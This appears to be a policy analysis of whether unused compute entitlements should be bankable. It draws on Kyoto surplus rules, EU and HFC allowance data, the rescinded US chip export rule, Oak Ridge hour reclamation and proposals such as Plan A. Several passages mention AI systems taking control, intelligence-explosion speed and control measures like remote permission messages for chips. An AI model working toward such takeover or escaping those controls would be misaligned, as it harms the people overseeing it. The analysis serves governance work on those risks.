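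Norway's case shows how tight the limit was. Its first-period assigned amount was roughly 250 million units, so it could buy about 5 million units left over from that period. According to projections in Kollmuss's paper, it would need to obtain about 89 million units for 2013–2020.

Countries without a second-period target could not have a reserve account, so they could not take part in this trade. That excluded Russia, which had the largest surplus of any country, at 5.8 billion units.

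### Stopping a new surplus

A limit on old units would have achieved little if countries had received too many new ones. Governments therefore added Article 3.7 ter to the Protocol, which cancels any new units above eight times a country's average yearly emissions in 2008–2010.

Kollmuss illustrates this with a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and chose a target of 80% of that level. It receives 1,500 × 0.8 × 8 = 9,600 units for the eight years. If it emitted an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2010, it may keep only 8,000 units, and the other 1,600 go into a cancellation account.

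Combined with the reserve rule, this could give a country a reason to accept a stricter target, which it could then meet without cutting emissions. Suppose the same country emits 1,100 tonnes a year, or 8,800 in total. It has only 8,000 usable units, but it may not cover the other 800 tonnes with its old surplus, because its emissions are still below the original 9,600. If it had chosen a target of 8,000 from the start, its emissions would have exceeded that target by 800 tonnes, and it could have covered them with 800 old units.

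The new article affected the overall balance more than the limit on purchases did. In the projections that Kollmuss used, countries with targets would have a surplus of 2.7 billion new units without the article and a shortfall of 2.2 billion with it. The article would remove 3.6 billion units, including 2.5 billion from Ukraine, 0.7 billion from Kazakhstan and 0.3 billion from Belarus.

The EU avoided this loss entirely by applying the article to its member states jointly, so that countries with strict targets made up for those with generous ones. If each state had applied it separately, they would have lost more than 2.7 billion units in total.

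Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had fewer options, and all three indicated that they might not ratify the second period. In a note to its target, Ukraine rejected any limit on the use of its surplus, which it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property". The threat to leave put pressure on the other parties because the article was part of a treaty amendment that needed ratification. But a country that left would have lost the right to sell its old units to those that stayed, which weakened the threat, particularly Ukraine's.

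### Pledges not to buy

Several likely buyers went further than the 2% limit. Australia, Japan, Monaco and Norway declared that they would not buy old AAUs. Switzerland promised not to use units acquired from other countries, and Liechtenstein promised not to use surplus units. The EU said that its climate legislation did not allow the use of old AAUs to meet its 2013–2020 targets.

The conference only took note of these declarations, so they did not have the force of the treaty. Some also required little of the countries that made them. Japan had no target for the second period and could not have bought old units under the Doha rules anyway. The Climate Change Authority, an Australian government advisory body, explains in *Relevant Kyoto Protocol rules* that Australia could still use its own surplus without restriction, since its pledge covered only other countries' units.

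Even so, the pledges removed most of the remaining demand. The countries that made them accounted for about 1.3 billion of the projected shortage of 2.2 billion units. Most of the rest came from Ukraine, which had its own surplus, and from Kazakhstan and Belarus. Those two had no targets for the first period, so their 2% purchase limit, read literally, came to zero.

Sellers therefore had billions of units and very few buyers. In the two-period example, carry-over supports the first-period price only when firms can carry forward more than the natural surplus. The Kyoto surplus far exceeded what buyers were allowed to take, so an extra old unit had almost no trading value, even though its owner could keep it.

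The EU's pledge still allowed one indirect use of old AAUs. Every Phase II allowance was backed by an AAU, so Kollmuss estimated that the EU might need up to 2 billion old AAUs to back the surplus that firms carried into Phase III. The version of Liechtenstein's pledge in Kollmuss's paper expressly exempts units connected with carry-over in the EU ETS, but the official record does not contain this exemption.

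Governments at Doha did not decide what would happen to any old units left after 2020. Most saw an AAU as a means of meeting a Kyoto target, with no value once there was no target to meet. If AAUs were property, as Ukraine maintained, their owners could seek recognition for them under a later climate agreement, and Kollmuss expected countries with a surplus to try.

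## What proposed and existing compute quotas say about unused entitlements

No country has run a market in rights to use AI compute, so the rules for unused entitlements come mostly from proposals. The most explicit proposal would let companies bank their entitlements without limit. A US export rule counted each country's chip purchases over three years, which amounts to carry-over within that time, but the government withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. At one large American supercomputing centre, by contrast, researchers lose hours they do not use.

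A compute entitlement can cover running chips, building them or buying them. Because chips last for years, a company that has used an entitlement to build or buy them can run them more intensively later, while a company with an unused entitlement to run chips has only the entitlement.

| Scheme | What it limits | Who holds the right | Can holders trade it? | Unused part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Allowances, proposed January 2026 | Power for running AI models | Large AI companies | Yes | Holders may keep it without limit |
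| Plan A permits, proposed July 2026 | Production of chips and robots | The highest bidders | Yes | No expiry in the terms quoted below |
| US export rule, country totals | Chips shipped to a country in 2025–2027 | Nobody; exporters apply for licences | No | Available until the end of 2027 |
| US export rule, small orders | Chips shipped to one buyer in a year | Each buyer | No | Lapses every year |
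| Oak Ridge supercomputer hours | Computer time in a calendar year | Research projects | No | The centre takes it back in stages |

### AI Allowances that companies can bank

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a yearly limit on the power that companies use for inference (running finished AI models). They leave out training because they fear that limiting it would harm research. The limit covers inference for consumers, so it would apparently not cover models that a company runs for its own research. They aim to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to slow AI down.

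Under Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, a governing body would give free allowances to every company whose computing exceeds a threshold. Companies could sell the allowances they don't need or save them for future years. Bornstein and Bedi set no limit on saving and no expiry date for saved allowances. They want harsh penalties for companies that exceed their allowances, but don't specify an amount.

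Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the company performs. B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the governing body could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. If a company actually needs power E per operation, its allowances cover A / E operations.

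Suppose a company performs 1,000 units of computation a year and the benchmark is 0.1 allowances per unit. With C at 1, it receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.08 per unit, it uses 80 and has 20 left to sell or bank. A less efficient company that needs 0.125 per unit has enough for only 800 units and must buy 25 more allowances to perform all 1,000.

The total number of allowances grows with the amount of computation, as China's carbon allowances grow with production. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and this to reduce total computation. But if the benchmark and a company's power needs both fall by half, the company can perform as much computation as before. The system therefore limits electricity use per operation more directly than it limits computation.

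Efficiency gains also let a banked allowance cover more computation, whereas a banked carbon allowance always covers one tonne of emissions. At 0.08 allowances per unit of computation, one allowance covers 12.5 units. If the company saves it until new chips have halved the power needed per unit, the same allowance covers 25.

Using banked allowances could even increase a company's later allocation. Bornstein and Bedi point to the EU's practice of basing free allocation on a two-year average of output. Suppose the efficient company banks 20 allowances in each of two years, then uses those 40 along with its usual 100 in the third. Its computation rises from 1,000 units to 1,750. The average for the second and third years is 1,375 units, so its next allocation would rise from 100 allowances to 137.5.

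The unit of the allowance also matters. Bornstein and Bedi illustrate their system with allowances of one megawatt. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts, an average of 35 megawatts, so it would need about 35 allowances.

A megawatt measures the rate of energy use, not an amount of energy. If an allowance lets a company draw one megawatt throughout a year, banking it raises the company's permitted draw by one megawatt in a later year. If the allowance instead covers the energy used in that time, 8,760 megawatt-hours, the company could use it up within a month by drawing 12 megawatts. Bornstein and Bedi do not choose between these two readings.

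### A proof that covers a single year

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform less computation under their system than without it. In their model, more computation improves a company's AI but costs money. A company that performs x units suffers a loss of x^(−k) from imperfect performance, where k describes how quickly extra computation helps. It also pays a for each unit. Without the system, the company keeps its total loss lowest by choosing

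x = (k / a)^(1 / (k + 1))

If it can sell spare allowances at a price of b per unit of computation, each unit it performs also costs it b in lost sales. Its best choice is then

x = (k / (a + b))^(1 / (k + 1))

For example, if k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company performs 10 units without the system. A price b of 0.01 reduces this to about 7.1.

The proof takes the allowance price as given. The size of the company's allocation doesn't appear in the second formula because it affects only how many allowances the company buys or sells. If every company in the example received enough allowances for 10 units, none would need to buy more. Unless companies wanted to bank allowances, the price would fall to zero, as it did in Phase I of the EU system, and every company would keep performing 10 units. To keep the price at 0.01 without banking, the governing body would have to issue allowances for only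 about 7.1 units per company.

Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company can be better off under their system if its allocation is large enough. In this example, the company gains only if it receives allowances for more than about 8.3 units. It uses 7.1, so it has to be a net seller to gain, and companies can't all be net sellers unless somebody banks the surplus allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that their model covers one year and leaves out banking. Their result on reduced use therefore does not apply to a year in which companies draw on banked allowances.

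Adding a bank to the model would not change the second formula at any given price, because a company that uses a saved allowance still gives up the chance to sell it. But the saved allowances would add to supply and lower the price, so companies would perform more computation. If each company had saved enough for three units, it could perform 10 units in a year when the governing body issued allowances for only seven per company.

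Companies would still do no more computing than they would without the system, since the allowance price cannot fall below zero, but they could far exceed the allowances issued for that year. This matters a great deal if the aim is to limit how much computing takes place at once, though little if it is to reduce total electricity use.

### Plan A's permits to build chips and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls its proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

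Under Plan A, countries would limit the growth of chip and robot production to a factor of four each year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote its terms for dividing this production among companies. Governments would sell permits to the highest bidder and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend, and companies could trade the permits freely. The quoted terms include neither an expiry date for permits nor a right to use them in a later year.

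A limit that quadruples every year would make old permits less important than they are in a carbon market, where the cap falls. Suppose governments sell permits for 100 million chips in the first year, 400 million in the second and 1.6 billion in the third. If companies carry forward 10 million unused permits from the first year, they add 2.5% to the supply in the second year, or only 0.6% if they wait until the third. Companies would have more to gain from borrowing next year's permits, because next year's limit would always be four times this year's.

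Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months. The total compute devoted to frontier AI models is growing at that rate, according to data from the research group Epoch AI that Growiec and colleagues cite. The limit still binds in the scenario because companies want to build even faster.

In a summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox instead mention a limit of one doubling a year. They may mean the growth of the whole economy, which is about 85% a year in the scenario, rather than the production of chips and robots.

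*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario's US limits for 2032 as 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If the government sold 80 million permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay about 340 million Americans the $45,000 dividend that the scenario describes for that year.

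At such prices, the rule for unused permits would matter a great deal to their owners. If permits expired, a robot maker that had bought 1,000 of them for $200 million and then suffered a factory delay would have to sell them before the deadline or lose the money. In Phase I of the EU system, most firms had received their allowances free, so many of those that let them expire lost only what they could have earned by selling them.

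Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots combined with a basic income. They add that companies would find permits harder to evade than a tax, because companies must buy the permits before they build anything. The comparison works for permits that companies use but doesn't cover unused ones, because a tax gives companies nothing to save for later.

The reviewer expects the limits to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. Such limits would also act as a form of carry-over, because a country that had built more before the agreement would be allowed more afterwards.

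### Chips as the stockpile

Under Plan A, the chips could matter more than any unused permits. The plan lets companies build a lot of computing capacity but restricts the research they can do with it. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by one of the plan's creators, reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls this capacity "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, companies could quickly redirect the chips to developing more capable AI. An expiry date for permits wouldn't prevent this, because the companies would already have used the permits to build the chips.

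The follow-up suggests a version of Plan A that would restrict compute more and research methods less. This would leave fewer chips to redirect and be easier to enforce. But the AI Futures Project preferred to let compute grow and hold back progress in algorithms, because secret projects can copy new algorithms but not chips.

The LessWrong reviewer doubts that faster progress after a breakdown would necessarily be more dangerous. The reviewer thinks the danger depends largely on how much people have learned by then about making AI systems share human aims, and that they would learn more in the years gained through the agreement, even as the stock of chips grew. The two effects work in opposite directions, and neither side of the exchange offers a measurement showing which is larger.

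### Limits set as a share, and permits weighted by risk

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit on how companies use the chips they already have. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute among uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then have to move compute from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

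In their example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After the change, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%. The company leaves 7% of its compute idle in both cases.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates AI progress, by about a year. They think that delay is too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the time to prepare a more lasting arrangement such as Plan A.

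Under a limit of this kind, whether a company can use leftover room later depends on the period over which the auditor measures the share. Suppose the limit applies to the average for a calendar year. A company that spent 5% of its compute on capabilities research for ten months could then spend 65% on it in November and December, about the same share as before the limit, and still average 15%. If the limit applied to each month, the company would have to stay at or below 15% throughout. A yearly average therefore in effect allows banking within the year.

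The idle 7% shows a physical difference between computing time and the right to use it. A chip that stands idle in March cannot provide those hours in April. Its owner can make up for them later by running that chip, or others, more than usual, but only if the rules allow it.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes auctioning permits for physical compute and weighting them by risk, so that developers have a financial reason to put safety first. If companies could carry over unused permits, the amount of compute those permits covered would depend on the risk of the project they were used for. For example, if a low-risk project needs one permit per unit of compute and a high-risk project needs three, 300 saved permits would cover 300 units for the first or 100 for the second.

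If the authority later moved a project from the higher category to the lower one, the same saved permits would cover three times as much compute. The authority would have to decide whether to apply the weight from when the permits were saved or from when they are used. The later weight would make more sense if the aim is to limit risk, because a saved permit does no harm until somebody uses it. Applying the later weight would also make the value of saved permits depend on the authority's future ratings.

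### Export limits that added up over three years

The US government came closer to putting compute quotas into practice in January 2025, when the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips. The rule largely exempted 18 close allies and kept existing restrictions on countries such as China and Russia. For most of the rest of the world, it capped total chip exports to each country.

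The rule counted chips by total processing performance, a regulatory measure of their speed. A country's basic allocation was 790 million units for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. This was a single total for all three years, so if exporters had shipped 10,000 H100s to a country in 2025, they could have shipped about 40,000 more in 2026 and 2027.

Buyers could therefore have postponed purchases without losing any of the country's allocation, much as EU firms could bank allowances within Phase I. They could also have bought all 50,000 chips in the first year. The allocation ended in 2027, so the government would have needed another rule to decide whether buyers could use any remainder in 2028.

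A separate limit applied to small orders. A buyer could receive chips equal to roughly 1,700 H100s in a calendar year without an individual licence, and these did not count towards the country's total. This limit reset every January, so a university that bought 700 H100s in 2025 could not have added the unused 1,000 or so to its limit for 2026.

The largest data-centre companies could qualify for other terms. One kind of approval let a company acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips in a country over two years. Another let companies from the United States and its close allies place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one restricted country. A company that had placed only 4% in a country had no unused units to save, but the amount it could still place there would have grown as it built more capacity elsewhere.

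None of these allocations was a tradable right. A country did not own the unused part of its total and could not sell it to another country. Exporters had to apply for licences, which the US government could grant or refuse. The limits applied to deliveries, not use, so a buyer could install chips over three years and then run them all at once.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. Nobody therefore learned whether buyers would have spread their purchases over the three years or rushed to buy before the shared allocation ran out. A rush seems plausible for countries with several competing buyers, because rivals could have used up the allocation while a company waited.

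### Supercomputer hours that researchers lose

Supercomputing centres have long had to decide what to do with unused computing time. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, a US Department of Energy centre in Tennessee, gives research projects free computing time through the INCITE programme. Each project receives a number of hours for the calendar year and cannot sell them.

According to the facility's user documentation, the centre can take back part of a project's remaining hours on two dates if the project has used too little of its allocation.

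| Date | Share of the year's hours used so far | Share of the remaining hours the centre may take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Less than 15% | Up to 15% |
| 1 May | Less than 10% | Up to 30% |
| 1 September | Less than 50% | Up to 33% |
| 1 September | Less than 33% | Up to 50% |
| 1 September | Less than 10% | Up to 75% |

A project that has used 50,000 of its million hours by 1 May can lose 285,000 of the remaining 950,000. If a project uses nothing before September, the centre can take 300,000 hours in May and 525,000 in September, leaving 175,000 for the rest of the year.

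The policy thus limits how much work a project can save for the end of the year. A project that has used half its hours by 1 September loses nothing and can use the other half in the remaining four months, running at about 1.5 times its average rate for the year. If the centre let projects keep all their hours until 31 December, a project could leave everything until September and run at three times the average.

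The thresholds also give projects a reason to run jobs of little value. At the end of August, a project that has used 480,000 of its million hours risks losing up to about 172,000. It can avoid this by quickly using another 20,000, whether or not the results are useful. A rule that reclaimed hours gradually would reduce this incentive, because crossing any one threshold would matter less.

Oak Ridge's allocations are less strict than a carbon cap in that a project that has used all its hours can still submit jobs, though at a lower priority than those of other projects. The centre would rather run such a job than leave the machine idle.

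A supercomputing centre has a practical reason to let unused hours expire that would not apply under a national cap on AI compute. The machine provides a limited number of hours each year, and the centre cannot store unused hours. If a project carried 200,000 hours into January, the centre would have to take them from somebody else's time that year. Under a national cap, companies would run their own chips, so a company that used saved entitlements would not take machine time from anyone. The government would instead have to decide whether it could accept the additional computing that year.

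## Carry-over under a compute cap: stockpiles, prices and peak use

If a government lets companies save unused compute entitlements, they may later use more than a year's worth at once. If the entitlements expire instead, Phase I of the EU ETS suggests that any surplus will push their price towards zero by the deadline. This inference from carbon markets fits rights to run chips better than rights to buy them, because companies can store chips.

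### Rights to buy chips and rights to run them

An acquisition right lets a company buy or build a stated amount of hardware, as Plan A's production permits do. A usage right lets it do a stated amount of computing, such as a number of chip-hours.

A company whose acquisition right is about to expire can buy chips early and store them. It can't carry the right into the next year, but it will already have the computing power it would otherwise have bought later. Firms in Phase I had few such options, since a power company could not emit a tonne of CO2 in 2007 in place of one it would need to emit in 2008.

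Nobody can store a chip-hour, so the holder of an expiring usage right must use or sell it before it lapses. If most companies have spare rights, buyers will pay almost nothing for them, and a company gains by running any job worth more than the electricity it uses. In the two-period example, firms whose allowances expire use them in the first period until the last one is worth nothing to them, even though an extra one in the second period would be worth 50. Oak Ridge's cut-off dates give researchers a similar reason to run unimportant jobs.

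A company could still benefit from some of this computing after the deadline. It might use its spare December hours to generate training data for next year's model. It might also start a training run in December and finish it in January, using two years' entitlements on one model. But stored chips are more flexible, because their owner can decide later what to run on them.

### Refrigerant gas that companies could store

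Since 2022, American companies have needed allowances that expire each year to produce or import hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), but they can store the gases themselves. HFCs are used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and most of them warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues the allowances under a law Congress passed in December 2020, and holders can neither use nor transfer them after 31 December. According to EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), a company needs an allowance only when it makes or imports the gas. It can generally use gas from its stock at any time.

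The table gives amounts in million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The figures for 2025 are preliminary.

| Year | Limit | Production plus imports, minus exports | Stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 309 | – |
| 2021 | None | 461 | – |
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 380.3 |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 348.5 |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 286.8 |
| 2025 | 181.5 | 170.1 | 278.5 |
| 2029 | 90.8 | – | – |

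At the end of 2025, companies held enough gas for a year and a half at the current limit, or three years at the 2029 limit. They had moved supply between years even though their allowances expired.

However, much of the stock probably dates from before the limits began. Supply rose by 49% in 2021, when companies did not yet need allowances, and EPA regards this as significant evidence of stockpiling. (EPA's text gives the increase as 150%, but its table shows that supply rose *to* about 150% of the 2020 level.) Recovery from the pandemic explains little of the rise, since supply in 2020 was only 2% lower than in 2019. Supply in 2021 was about 150 million tonnes above the average of the two previous years, an excess equal to two fifths of the stock at the end of 2022.

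Once the limits applied, the stock shrank every year, by 27% in total. Companies also let some allowances lapse instead of turning them all into stored gas. In 2023 they left 13.0 million of 273.5 million unused, or 4.8%, according to EPA's *HFC Data Hub*. More than half of these belonged to one producer, Arkema, and another fifth were allowances for special uses such as inhalers and semiconductors. Everyone else left only about 1.4% of their allowances unused. The practical reasons EPA gives include delays at ports and importers having too few allowances left to cover a foreign supplier's minimum order.

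HFCs provide good evidence that companies will store a product before a limit takes effect, but weaker evidence that expiring allowances make them store more. Companies used nearly all their allowances, but they might have done so anyway because the gas was in demand. A better test will come in 2027 and 2028, just before the limit halves. If companies turn expiring allowances into stored gas, the stock should stop falling or even grow.

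By inference, AI companies might also build their largest stockpile before a cap on chip purchases takes effect. HFC companies could buy as much as they liked in the year between the law and the first limit. A government that announced a chip cap a year ahead would give AI companies the same opportunity, and rules on unused rights would not affect the chips they bought in that time.

HFC companies can turn old stock into new allowances by exporting it and asking EPA for extra allowances in return. In 2022, gas bought before the limits began made up about 5% of the exports for which companies gave a purchase date in these requests. By 2025 its share was 26%, or 5.6 million tonnes. EPA suggests that companies are exporting older gases with a strong warming effect so that they can import the kinds customers now want. If a compute authority granted new purchase rights for exported chips, companies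 could similarly exchange chips bought before the cap for the right to buy newer ones.

### What an expiring right to buy would be worth

Because companies can store chips, a surplus of expiring purchase rights need not push their price to zero. Suppose a chip costs c today, and the same computing power will cost c / g next year because hardware improves by a factor of g. The interest rate is r, and companies expect a purchase right to cost P next year. A company that buys now spends c × (1 + r) in next year's money. If it waits, it pays c / g for the hardware and P for the right. Leaving aside warehouse costs, it should therefore buy early and store the chip if

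P > c × (1 + r − 1/g)

Bornstein and Bedi value an Nvidia H100 at $30,000. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and the interest rate is 10%, storing one for a year is profitable when companies expect the right to cost more than about $11,600. Storing it for two years requires an expected price above $21,000. Obsolescence discourages hoarding, but a tight enough cap can still make it profitable.

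The same assumptions give the value of a spare purchase right just before it expires:

V = (P + c/g) / (1 + r) − c

or zero if this is negative.

| Expected price of a right next year | Value today if companies can save the right | Value today if the right expires but they can store the chip |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9,100 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $18,200 | $7,700 |
| $40,000 | $36,400 | $25,800 |

A spare usage right that expired would be worth nothing in all three cases. In the lower rows, the last two columns differ by about $10,500, which is what a company loses by owning ageing hardware for a year. If usage rights expire, the company has to bear this loss but can still accumulate computing power.

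Stored HFCs can become obsolete too. HFC-125, which made up more than half of the stock at the end of 2023, is an ingredient of the refrigerant R-410A. EPA expects R-410A's share of new stationary air conditioners to fall from 43% in 2020 to zero by 2030. The gas keeps some value because owners of older machines need it for repairs. Old chips also keep some value, since a company can use them to serve customers when they are no longer good enough to train its best model.

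If the purpose of a cap is safety, saved purchase rights may be better than stored chips. An authority can cancel rights in its registry or suspend their use in an emergency, much as the EU invalidates allowances in its reserve. Taking chips out of private warehouses would be harder. If rights expired, companies would have a reason to buy chips early and store them, and the authority would have to find and guard those chips. Expiry would make more sense if the cap also limited how many chips a company could own.

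### When the danger lies in the largest training run

Timing could matter much more for AI compute than for carbon dioxide. If the main danger is that someone trains a model of unprecedented capability, the largest amount of compute one developer can use in a single training run matters more than the total used over several years.

In the two-period example, unrestricted banking raises second-period use to 130, against a cap of 100. If that cap was meant to prevent a run larger than 100 units, it fails, because banking lets companies exceed 100 without breaking any rule.

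If entitlements can be traded, one developer could buy all 100 units and put them into one run, even without banking. A cap on the industry's total is therefore a loose limit on the largest run. Banking loosens it further by letting a developer add entitlements from earlier years to those it buys from others.

Companies can use saved entitlements only if they have spare chips. If they hold entitlements for 130 units of work in a year but their chips can perform only 120, usage peaks at 120. Carry-over is therefore most dangerous when companies own far more hardware than the cap lets them run. A usage cap that left chips idle would create this situation, as would a purchase rule that encouraged companies to stockpile chips.

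### A separate limit on each run

One reply to this objection is to limit the size of training runs directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval.

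A limit of this kind could exist alongside tradable, bankable entitlements. Suppose a company receives entitlements to 3 × 10^24 operations a year and has saved 2 × 10^24 from the year before. Without a run limit, it could put all 5 × 10^24 into one model, about as much as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. With the limit, it could train five models at the threshold but none above it. It could still save entitlements for a busy year, so banking would continue to support the price.

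The limit has to cover all the computing that goes into a model. A yearly cap on each model would let a company train from December into January and use both years' limits on the same model. Limiting the size of a cluster slows down a large run but doesn't rule it out. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 260 of them can perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, and about 65 can do so in a year.

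Even a well-enforced run limit becomes less strict as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect that better algorithms and data will make models trained at their threshold more capable, potentially by a lot, by the time their proposed treaty takes effect. They would let governments change the thresholds later. The same progress increases what saved usage rights can accomplish. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, 20 units saved for two years can do as much as 80 units could when they were saved. An authority could offset this by halving saved units every year, the reverse of Kling and Rubin's proposal to pay interest on banked permits.

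The reply is weaker if the danger comes from how much computing happens at one time. A company could use a large bank to run many AI researchers at once, each working on better algorithms, without training any model above the limit. Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A concerns this kind of feedback. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

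If that relationship also holds for smaller changes, 130 units instead of 100 would make the explosion about 20% faster, and 200 units about 60% faster. Forethought calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, Plan A's growing stock of chips would make the explosion 25 times as fast as it would be without the extra hardware. On these figures, a moderate bank of usage rights has a real downside, but the number of chips matters much more.

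A limit on total use in any month or year would address this danger more directly but would make banking less valuable. If second-period use in the example could not exceed 110, the first-period price would stay at zero, as it does under a carry-over limit of 10. A run limit avoids this trade-off only if large runs are the main concern.

### How growth shrinks old savings

A bank's effect depends on its size relative to later caps. If companies leave 20 units unused under a flat cap of 100, they can add 20% to the next year's supply. If the cap grows fourfold each year, as under Plan A, the same 20 units equal 5% of the next year's cap of 400 and 1.25% of the following year's cap of 1,600.

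Repeated saving makes the difference larger. Suppose companies save 20% of each year's cap for five years without using any of the savings. Under a flat cap of 100 units, they end up with 100 units, enough to double their computing in the sixth year. If the cap instead quadruples each year, they save 20, 80, 320, 1,280 and 5,120 units, a total of 6,820. But the sixth year's cap is 102,400, so these savings add less than 7%.

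| Growth of the cap | 20 units as a share of next year's cap | As a share of the following year's cap | Five years of saving 20%, as a share of the sixth year's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 1.26 times a year | 16% | 13% | 53% |
| 2 times a year | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 4 times a year | 5% | 1.25% | 6.7% |
| 5 times a year | 4% | 0.8% | 5% |

If the cap grows by a factor of g each year and companies save a share s, the last column can never exceed s / (g − 1). With fourfold growth and 20% savings, this limit is 6.7%, however long they save. There is no such limit if the cap is flat.

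The table's middle rows may be the most relevant to Plan A in the long run. In the figures that Forethought quotes from the plan's supplement, the world's stock of compute grows each year by a factor of about 5 from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.26 to 2 from 2034 to 2040. If entitlements followed the same path, unlimited saving would do little harm in the early years, but once growth slowed, it could let companies build up half a year's compute or more.

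A shrinking cap instead makes existing stockpiles larger relative to each year's supply. When the HFC limit halves in 2029, each tonne in stock will equal twice as large a share of the year's supply. Likewise, if a government tightened a compute cap in response to new dangers, quota saved from earlier years would matter more just when the government wanted less computing.

Growth also affects whether companies want to save. If the price of an entitlement equals the total amount companies are willing to spend divided by the number of entitlements, then a fivefold rise in spending under a cap that grows fourfold raises the price by 25%, and saving pays at any interest rate below 25%. If spending only triples, the price falls by 25% and nobody would save on purpose, although companies could still keep an accidental surplus. Companies therefore build a large bank deliberately under a fast-growing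 cap only if they expect demand to grow even faster.

These shares are for the whole market, and a single company's use could rise by much more. If one developer normally uses 10 units a year and holds all 20 saved units, it can triple its computing in one year while the industry's total rises by only 20%. An authority worried about one developer moving far ahead would have to track who holds the saved units as well as how many there are.

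### Rivals who hoard

An AI company could save entitlements to keep them away from competitors, a motive that matters little in carbon markets. A power company gains little by making a cement maker pay more for its allowances. But an AI developer that stops its closest rival from training a new model may win customers or reach an important capability first.

Expiry makes it expensive for a developer to hold back its rivals by buying entitlements it doesn't need. Suppose 1% of the year's entitlements costs $1 billion and a developer buys an extra 10% of the total. If the extra entitlements expire, it has spent $10 billion to hold back its rivals for one year and has to spend a similar amount to do it again. If it can bank them and the price rises by 5%, in line with the interest rate, it can sell them a year later for $10.5 billion and recover its money with interest.

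Hoarding would cost the developer something in practice, because its purchases would raise the price it paid and its later sales would lower the price it received. A fast-growing cap would also make its hoard matter less each year. Still, free banking removes most of the cost of denying entitlements to a rival, and this objection is stronger for compute than for carbon. Many of the largest bidders in EU auctions buy for power companies and factories, whereas the biggest buyers in a compute market could be the few developers that compete most closely with one another.

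The authority could limit how many entitlements one company may hold, for example to one year of its normal use. This would be easier than distinguishing hoarding from caution. A developer's account would look the same whether it had banked entitlements to block a rival or had postponed a training run because its new data centre was late.

The allocation rules can also discourage companies from selling. Few HFC allowances were traded at first, and EPA suggests that some companies feared a sale would count against them in later allocations. The share of general allowances traded rose from 6.5% in 2023 to 12.0% in 2025. EPA had barred some newer companies from selling before 2024, which accounts for part of the increase. If a compute authority based future entitlements on past use, as Bornstein and Bedi's formula does, companies would have the same reason not to let a competitor use their share.

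### Saving before leaving an agreement

A country's saved rights matter before it leaves an international agreement, because afterwards the limits no longer apply to it. Under a flat cap of 100 units a year, a country that had saved 20 units a year for five years could legally use 200 in its last year as a member and train its models before leaving. Other governments might suspect its intentions, but they could not accuse it of a violation.

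Saved purchase rights could provide similar cover. A country could leave them unused for years, buy large numbers of chips shortly before withdrawing and keep the chips after it left. Factories can make only so many chips at short notice, which limits such a rush. An agreement could also require a year's notice of withdrawal and freeze a country's saved rights as soon as it gave notice. A country could still use its rights before giving notice, so the agreement would also need to limit how quickly members could use them.

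A country that expected the agreement to fail would have little reason to save purchase rights, because a right is worth something only while the agreement lasts, whereas chips keep working after it ends. It would probably use its rights as early as possible, whether or not they expired. Allowing carry-over would therefore do most to prevent chip stockpiling among countries that trusted the agreement. Other countries might see a sudden fall in one country's saved rights as a sign that it was preparing to leave.

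The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to deter such a departure by making chips vulnerable. The United States and China would place almost all their data centres in third countries, where the other could destroy them, and the chips would need regular permission messages from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the other side from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

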